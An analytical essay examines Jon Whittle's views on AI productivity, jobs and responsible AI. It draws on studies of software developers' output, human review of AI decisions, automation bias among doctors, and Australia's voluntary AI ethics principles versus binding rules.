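Programming is the best place to test Whittle's view, because programmers took up AI early and their work leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

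The company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers went from about 21 pull requests a month to 44. The announcement itself had little effect. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept growing as they used it more. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46%, and that trends across the company account for the rest of the doubling. The code changes also got larger, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces to hit the target.

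Reviewing then became the bottleneck, because the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. It coped largely by letting AI do more of the reviewing. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and that they could not tell how valuable the extra code was.

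This partly counts against Whittle's claim that the gains have not reached organisations. Individual gains at this company added up to far more finished code within a year. But the firm was an unusually favourable case, with no limits on AI use, and producing more code does not necessarily make the product better.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at later stages of the process. They compared more than 100,000 developers who had adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With all the tools, including agents that work on their own, developers made 180% more commits, which are saved batches of changes. They worked on 50% more projects but put out only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that people can install. The researchers also checked four app marketplaces, where new apps had become more common but their total use in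 the first three months, judged by downloads or ratings, had not risen in any of the four.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to extra code being a poor substitute for human effort later in the process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions. If code *C* and human effort *H* matter equally (an assumption made here for illustration), the standard formula for output is (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3). When both are 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Larger gains would require more human effort, or AI that takes over the later steps too.

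That is very close to Whittle's argument, but it adds numbers and a more specific diagnosis. Even a well-run company, not just a "dumb" one, gains little from speeding up a step that was not holding it back. In an MIT Sloan article, Demirer advises managers to look for where people spend too much of their time and see whether AI can help there.

### Gains that arrive late

Defenders of AI can reply that it is too early to judge. Companies spent heavily on computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, and productivity rose only where they also reorganised work and trained people. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have since argued that such delays are normal. While a company redesigns its work, the statistics count the hours spent but not the know-how gained, so productivity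 looks worse than it is until the investment pays off.

Whittle accepts that AI may make organisations more productive, and the 2023 essay called a long-run gain for society very likely. In 2025 he added that this gain is not guaranteed, since economists still dispute how mobile phones and social media affected productivity. In a survey of 6,000 executives, more than 80% saw no effect from AI on productivity or employment, according to The Week's *Is AI really enabling productivity gains?* However, only 69% of the businesses used AI, so executives at the rest had no effect to report.

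Whittle's statement in July 2025 that AI "clearly" had not affected national productivity is now harder to defend, at least for the United States. Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (2026), reports that Jason Furman, President Obama's former chief economist, now agrees with Brynjolfsson that the national figures show a boost from AI. Two economists' reading of the data doesn't settle the question, and Whittle was writing about Australia, but if they are right, AI took less time than computers did to raise national productivity.

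### Jobs

Whittle sees little sign so far of the mass layoffs that some technology executives have predicted. On the Melbourne Business School podcast he cited a new Australian government report that found none across the economy. He suspects that some companies that blame AI for job cuts are "AI washing", where a firm whose share price has fallen tells investors that it is embracing automation because that sounds better than the real reason. He added that it is hard to know how common this is.

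He does see some pressure on junior staff, in the United States and elsewhere. The best-known American evidence is a 2025 study of payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. Such a fall can easily be hidden in a national total, so graduates may struggle to find a first job even without mass layoffs.

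This seems to conflict with the finding that AI helps less experienced workers most. One possible explanation is that employers have less reason to hire beginners when AI, or fewer beginners using it, can do the same work. When the podcast's host asked Whittle whether AI mainly helps junior or senior people, he called productivity a red herring and didn't answer.

He thinks manual work is the next area to watch, though probably not within a couple of years. He said that more than 140 companies in China alone are building humanoid robots, and that people can already buy one to empty the dishwasher, with a human operator taking over remotely when it gets stuck. Robots still struggle with things people find easy. His team at CSIRO built robots that could climb over rubble underground and came equal first in an international competition, but they fell over on the wet grass outside the lab.

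## What does he say responsible use requires of an organisation?

Whittle's research asked how ethical principles could reach the people who build software. When he advises company leaders, he asks why they want AI, who should run it and which of its decisions a person needs to check.

### Values in software

The first line of work began before he joined Data61. In *A Case for Human Values in Software Engineering* (2019), Whittle, Ferrario and colleagues argued that engineers have good methods for making software secure, fast and profitable, but hardly any for making it fair or transparent. One of their examples was Volkswagen, which designed software to cheat emissions tests although "responsible thinking" was one of its official values. Its chief executive resigned and its share price fell by 30%.

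Programmers therefore need values stated in a form they can use. The researchers started from a list of ten values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz drew up from surveys in 68 countries, and asked each project's team and customers which ones mattered to them. They then described each chosen value in what they called a values portrait. "Reputation" might become "will not embarrass me", which leads to a design decision, such as making a device people carry in public look ordinary. One team member acted as a "critical friend" and objected when a decision went against the agreed values.

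They tried this with non-profit organisations, on projects that included an anxiety tracker for autistic adults and an information system for homeless people. Some designs changed as a result, but the researchers had no comparison projects and had picked customers who already had clear ideas about their values. The method also doesn't prescribe which values to hold. Schwartz's list is morally neutral, so wealth counts as much as social justice.

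By 2023 Whittle was making a more openly moral case. He told The Brilliant that economics largely drives the design of AI and that he would put social responsibility first, so that "we get the society we want and not one that occurs by accident".

### From principle to practice

His 2023 essay for ATSE, "What is responsible AI anyway?", defines responsible AI as developing and using AI so that it benefits individuals, groups and society while minimising the risk of harm. He treats responsibility as a matter of degree, for example crediting ChatGPT for its guardrails while faulting its remaining biases. He also considers the energy it uses and the low-paid workers in Africa who labelled violent and racist text so that ChatGPT could avoid producing it. He considers these wider effects arguably more important than how an organisation manages its own systems, and harder to control.

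Australia's AI Ethics Principles date from 2019, the year before he took over Data61. They are voluntary, and Trend, Zhu and Lu (2023) explain them for general readers:

- Human, societal and environmental wellbeing
- Human-centred values, including respect for rights, diversity and autonomy
- Fairness
- Privacy protection and security
- Reliability and safety
- Transparency and explainability
- Contestability, meaning that people can challenge what an AI system does to them
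- Accountability

Few people would object to any of these, and few engineers would know what to do about them on a Monday morning. Whittle told a Sydney conference in March 2023 that they were "quite difficult to operationalise", according to InnovationAus' *Data61 puts AI ethics into practice*. Data61's Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue is meant to help. Trend (2023) describes it as a set of reusable practices for reducing risk. (In software engineering, a pattern is a written-up solution to a problem that keeps recurring.)

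For reliability and safety, Whittle's essay suggests quarantining a new AI feature until it has shown that it works responsibly in the field. An insurer that wanted AI to assess claims could, for instance, have it assess real claims alongside staff for three months, without any of its answers reaching customers. The insurer would then compare the two sets of decisions and release the feature only if the AI's error rate was below a limit fixed beforehand. An auditor can check whether the insurer followed this procedure, which isn't possible with a mere promise to be reliable.

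Fairness is harder to handle this way, because people running a trial will find unfair treatment only if they think to look for it. The system that marked down job applicants who had taken time off for children might have passed an accuracy test, since it was picking the people its developers had told it to prefer. Whittle's remedy for such blind spots is to bring more women into the profession. He told The Brilliant that women made up 55% of Data61's latest recruits. A mixed team is more likely to ask how a system affects parents, but could still forget. Comparing the results for applicants with and without career breaks would expose the problem regardless of who was on the team, so an organisation needs to run that test as well as recruit more women.

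He also wants computing students to learn to ask such questions. Most take a single compulsory ethics subject in a three-year degree and, he says, forget all of it. As dean at Monash, he considered putting ethics into every computing subject so that it would come up in nearly every assignment. He called this "the only way to make a change", but reported no results.

### Advice to leaders

In 2026 Whittle advised company leaders to start with their organisation's purpose, work out what is stopping them from achieving it, and then ask whether AI would help. Many start with AI instead. He told We Not Me that companies run workshops and end up with a room full of post-it notes, without having asked what problem they are trying to solve. In Melbourne Business School's *How executives can develop AI literacy*, he put this down to the fear of missing out.

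The next step is to decide how ambitious to be. In *Disruptor, Adapter or Watcher*, an interview published by the software company Workday, Bebbington reports that Whittle expects every company to make this choice, because otherwise some departments will push for transformation while others make small improvements. He doesn't expect every company to disrupt its industry.

Whittle thinks who should lead an organisation's AI work depends on how much the organisation wants to change. He told Melbourne Business School's podcast that about 90% of the organisations he works with put their chief technology or information officer in charge of AI. He thinks that is fine for small improvements, but that a company that wants to change its business model should at least have another executive, such as the head of personnel, share the job. He says it could also appoint a chief AI officer, who should report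 to the chief executive, because reporting to the technology chief would put the technology team back in charge.

He says that "every leader has to be an AI leader", meaning that leaders should know enough to ask good questions and recognise nonsense. In one of his examples, about security, an employee is unlikely to stumble on a confidential file left on a shared drive, but an AI agent searching the drive will find it at once.

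The best support for his advice on who should lead is *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026), a Stanford report based on interviews about 51 AI projects at 41 organisations. At one company, an attempt led by the technology chief failed, and a second succeeded when the chief executive and the head of talent helped lead it. The researchers credit this kind of joint leadership in eight cases. But they selected projects that had eventually worked, so they can't say how many jointly led projects fail.

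Some of his tips conflict with things he says elsewhere. He told Workday that "training is not the thing" and that people learn faster by experimenting, yet his ten-to-one budget rule includes training among the costs he wants companies to cover. By "training" he may have meant only short courses on writing prompts. He also advises executives to treat AI tools like a human and give them feedback, though he complains that people humanise the technology.

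### From social responsibility to competitive advantage

Whittle's goal has also shifted. In 2023 he wanted to reverse the economic priorities of AI design. In 2026 he warned Workday's audience that using AI only for efficiency brings no competitive advantage, because everyone is doing it, and urged them to look for growth and new revenue.

His change of job probably explains much of this, because the boards and executives he now advises need a business reason to act. He told We Not Me that he chose this work after listing which parts of his job gave him energy and which drained it.

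The change is partly one of emphasis. The 2019 article already used Volkswagen's losses to argue that ignoring values is bad for business. In January 2026 Whittle still advised putting the human at the centre of any AI project, and *AI for Business* has a part on ethics, security and the environment. But "start from your purpose" is a weaker requirement than "put social responsibility first". Starting from purpose worked well for Data61 because a national science agency exists for the public's benefit. An online bookmaker could follow all of his advice on purpose, ambition and leadership and still use AI to get customers to bet more, which is the kind of manipulation he warned about in 2021.

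### Four ways of using AI

Whittle thinks that most guidance on responsible AI is too abstract for an employee who simply wants to know how to use a chatbot to write a document. When he began working on the subject about six years ago, there was too little guidance, and now there are hundreds of frameworks. Whittle, in *What does Responsible AI really mean?*, offers a simpler scheme, inspired by one of Danny Liu's:

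| Way of using AI | What the person does | When Whittle thinks it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender | Accepts the answer without checking it | Simple questions, such as who stars in a film |
| Verify | Checks facts and sources, but leaves most of the work to AI | Some situations |
| Partner | Brings ideas, challenges the AI's and develops them together | Most of the time, and always for something like a large organisation's strategy |
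| Reject | Discards the answer and works without AI | When AI misses the point or is slower |

He suggests asking a chatbot to estimate, from past conversations, how often its user falls into each category. Claude put him in the Partner category 60–70% of the time. He advises taking such numbers "with a very large pinch of salt", and notes that Claude can't easily see when he rejects its work because he often just leaves the conversation.

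The scheme is a good check on lazy work, but it doesn't answer some of the ethical questions he raises. He opens the essay with a busy person who has AI draft a reference letter from a few dot points. The recipient takes the letter for the sender's considered judgement. Using AI as a partner deals with that case, because the sender would have to think about the candidate. In another case, a company wins a contract with a bid that AI mostly wrote, beating a much smaller firm that had a better solution but wrote its bid by hand. Whittle discusses only how each way of using AI would affect the quality of the bid. A company that used AI as a partner would write a stronger bid, which would put the smaller firm at an even greater disadvantage.

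### Which decisions go to a person

Whittle says an organisation that tries to check every AI decision will only slow itself down. He would let AI make the low-risk decisions and send the riskier ones to a person. He said on the Melbourne Business School podcast that research from Stanford puts the "sweet spot" at about 80% for AI and 20% for people.

MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI* shows how the phone company One New Zealand sorts its decisions by how much damage a mistake would do and how clearly the data determine the answer.

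- Choosing which customers a marketing campaign should reach is clear-cut, and mistakes cost little, so an AI agent does most of the work. Staff still look over its lists while they gain confidence in it.
- Upgrading a customer's plan is also clear-cut, but mistakes are expensive. The company's leaders ruled that it must never get a price wrong, and they use that limit to decide what agents may do alone. They try each agent on a small group of customers first.
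- Managing power use across the network is risky, and there is no single right answer, because it means trading reliability against cost. AI makes recommendations and people decide.

Under Whittle's rule, which is based only on risk, every plan upgrade would go to a person. One New Zealand can automate some of them because it can state exactly what would count as a mistake.

No fixed share of reviews suits every organisation. A review is worth doing when it saves more on average than it costs, and the average saving is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the loss if it is, times the chance that the reviewer catches the mistake. Suppose the AI is wrong 2% of the time, reviewers catch 60% of its mistakes, and a review costs $3. Checking a $30 refund then saves 36 cents, and checking a $2,000 refund saves $24. A shop that gives mostly small refunds should therefore check very few of them,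 while a company that pays mostly large claims should check nearly all.

The Stanford research doesn't show that 80% is the best share either. Whittle didn't name the research, but it is almost certainly *The Enterprise AI Playbook*, in which Pereira and colleagues divided projects into three groups. In "escalation" projects, AI handles at least 80% of the work alone and people review exceptions or a sample. In "approval" projects, a person approves every output, and in "collaboration" projects, people and AI work together throughout. The median productivity gain was 71% for escalation and 30% for approval, but 80% is only the minimum share for the escalation group. That group would also include a food delivery company in the report that lets AI settle 90–95% of complaints about orders.

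Pereira and colleagues warn that the gap partly reflects the kind of work. Companies use escalation where there are many cases and mistakes are easy to correct, and approval where the stakes are high or the law requires it. The companies also reported most of the gains themselves, and the figures measure productivity, not how many bad decisions got through.

Whittle added that "all the evidence" shows that humans cannot oversee every decision. This report is evidence against that. Doctors approved every AI-written clinical note, as the law required, and those projects still gained 66% on average. Field service projects that used approval gained 80%, compared with 71% for customer support projects that used escalation.

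Most companies are more cautious than his rule requires. Fortune (2025) reported a survey of 603 business and technology leaders in which only 6% fully trusted AI agents to run core processes on their own, and 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks. Two companies that sell the technology sponsored the survey, so they had little reason to understate trust.

### Whether the person catches the mistake

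Sending the risky 20% to a person helps only if that person notices when the AI is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly in a randomised trial in Pakistan. The researchers gave 44 doctors six cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others, even though all 44 had taken 20 hours of AI training. Some of that gap comes from losing good advice rather than following bad advice, and a real system would not be wrong so often, but expertise and training did not fully protect the doctors.

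The problem does not seem limited to medicine, since consultants did worse with GPT-4 on the misleading exercise and programmers approved AI's code without comment. Fortune (2026) reported an experiment in which 244 consultants used GPT-4 on a complex business problem. The researchers concluded that "keep humans in the loop" is incomplete advice because it covers three very different ways of working. They call one group "self-automators", a name reminiscent of Whittle's Surrender.

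A company that follows Whittle's rule should therefore measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch, for example by slipping known mistakes into their queue. If they catch few, sending them more decisions will add delay without adding much safety.

### Principles without enforcement

Whittle writes that company policies on AI "are useless if they are not enforced", and that most organisations write them without setting up any enforcement. The same objection applies to Australia's eight principles.

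Some evidence suggests that principles alone change little. In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave software developers and students ethical dilemmas from their field. Telling participants to consider the profession's code of ethics had no observable effect on their decisions. The Responsible AI Index 2024, commissioned by the National AI Centre, found that 78% of Australian businesses believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but only 29% were right. The gap may be widening as companies adopt AI agents. Deloitte (2026) found that 74% of companies planned to use agents within two years, while 21% had a mature way of governing them.

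The campaign group Reset.Tech, which supports binding rules, argued in 2023 that few companies had adopted Australia's voluntary code on misinformation, and that letting industry draft another code had led to lower safety standards than those in other countries. HTI (2024), a research institute in Sydney, wanted legislation that regulators would enforce, in response to a government proposal for ten mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI. Scimex reported the proposal alongside a new voluntary standard.

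The government later abandoned the mandatory version. ADM+S, a research centre that studies automated decisions, complained that the government now seems to expect courts, agencies and businesses to work out for themselves how old laws apply to AI. Toby Walsh, a leading AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the National Press Club that social media "should have been a wake-up call", according to ABC News. *Australia backs new AI office as tech leaders urge standards* (Tarre, 2026) reported that Australia backed a new AI office in July 2026 and that technology companies responded by asking for standards.

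Binding rules can fail too. Whittle gives the example of New York's auditors, who couldn't agree on what counted as AI. Engineers would also need something like the Pattern Catalogue to work out how to comply with a law that demands reliable AI. But such a law would give companies that ignore the catalogue a reason to use it.

Whittle has said little about which approach he prefers. The 2019 article said that new legal frameworks might emerge to enforce human values in software, and suggested that companies could prepare evidence for regulators. His 2023 advice to regulators and his call for a code of conduct in science don't show whether he wants binding laws. He appears to have taken no public position on the mandatory guardrails. He was running part of a government agency when the government proposed them, which may explain his silence then, but not his silence since he left.
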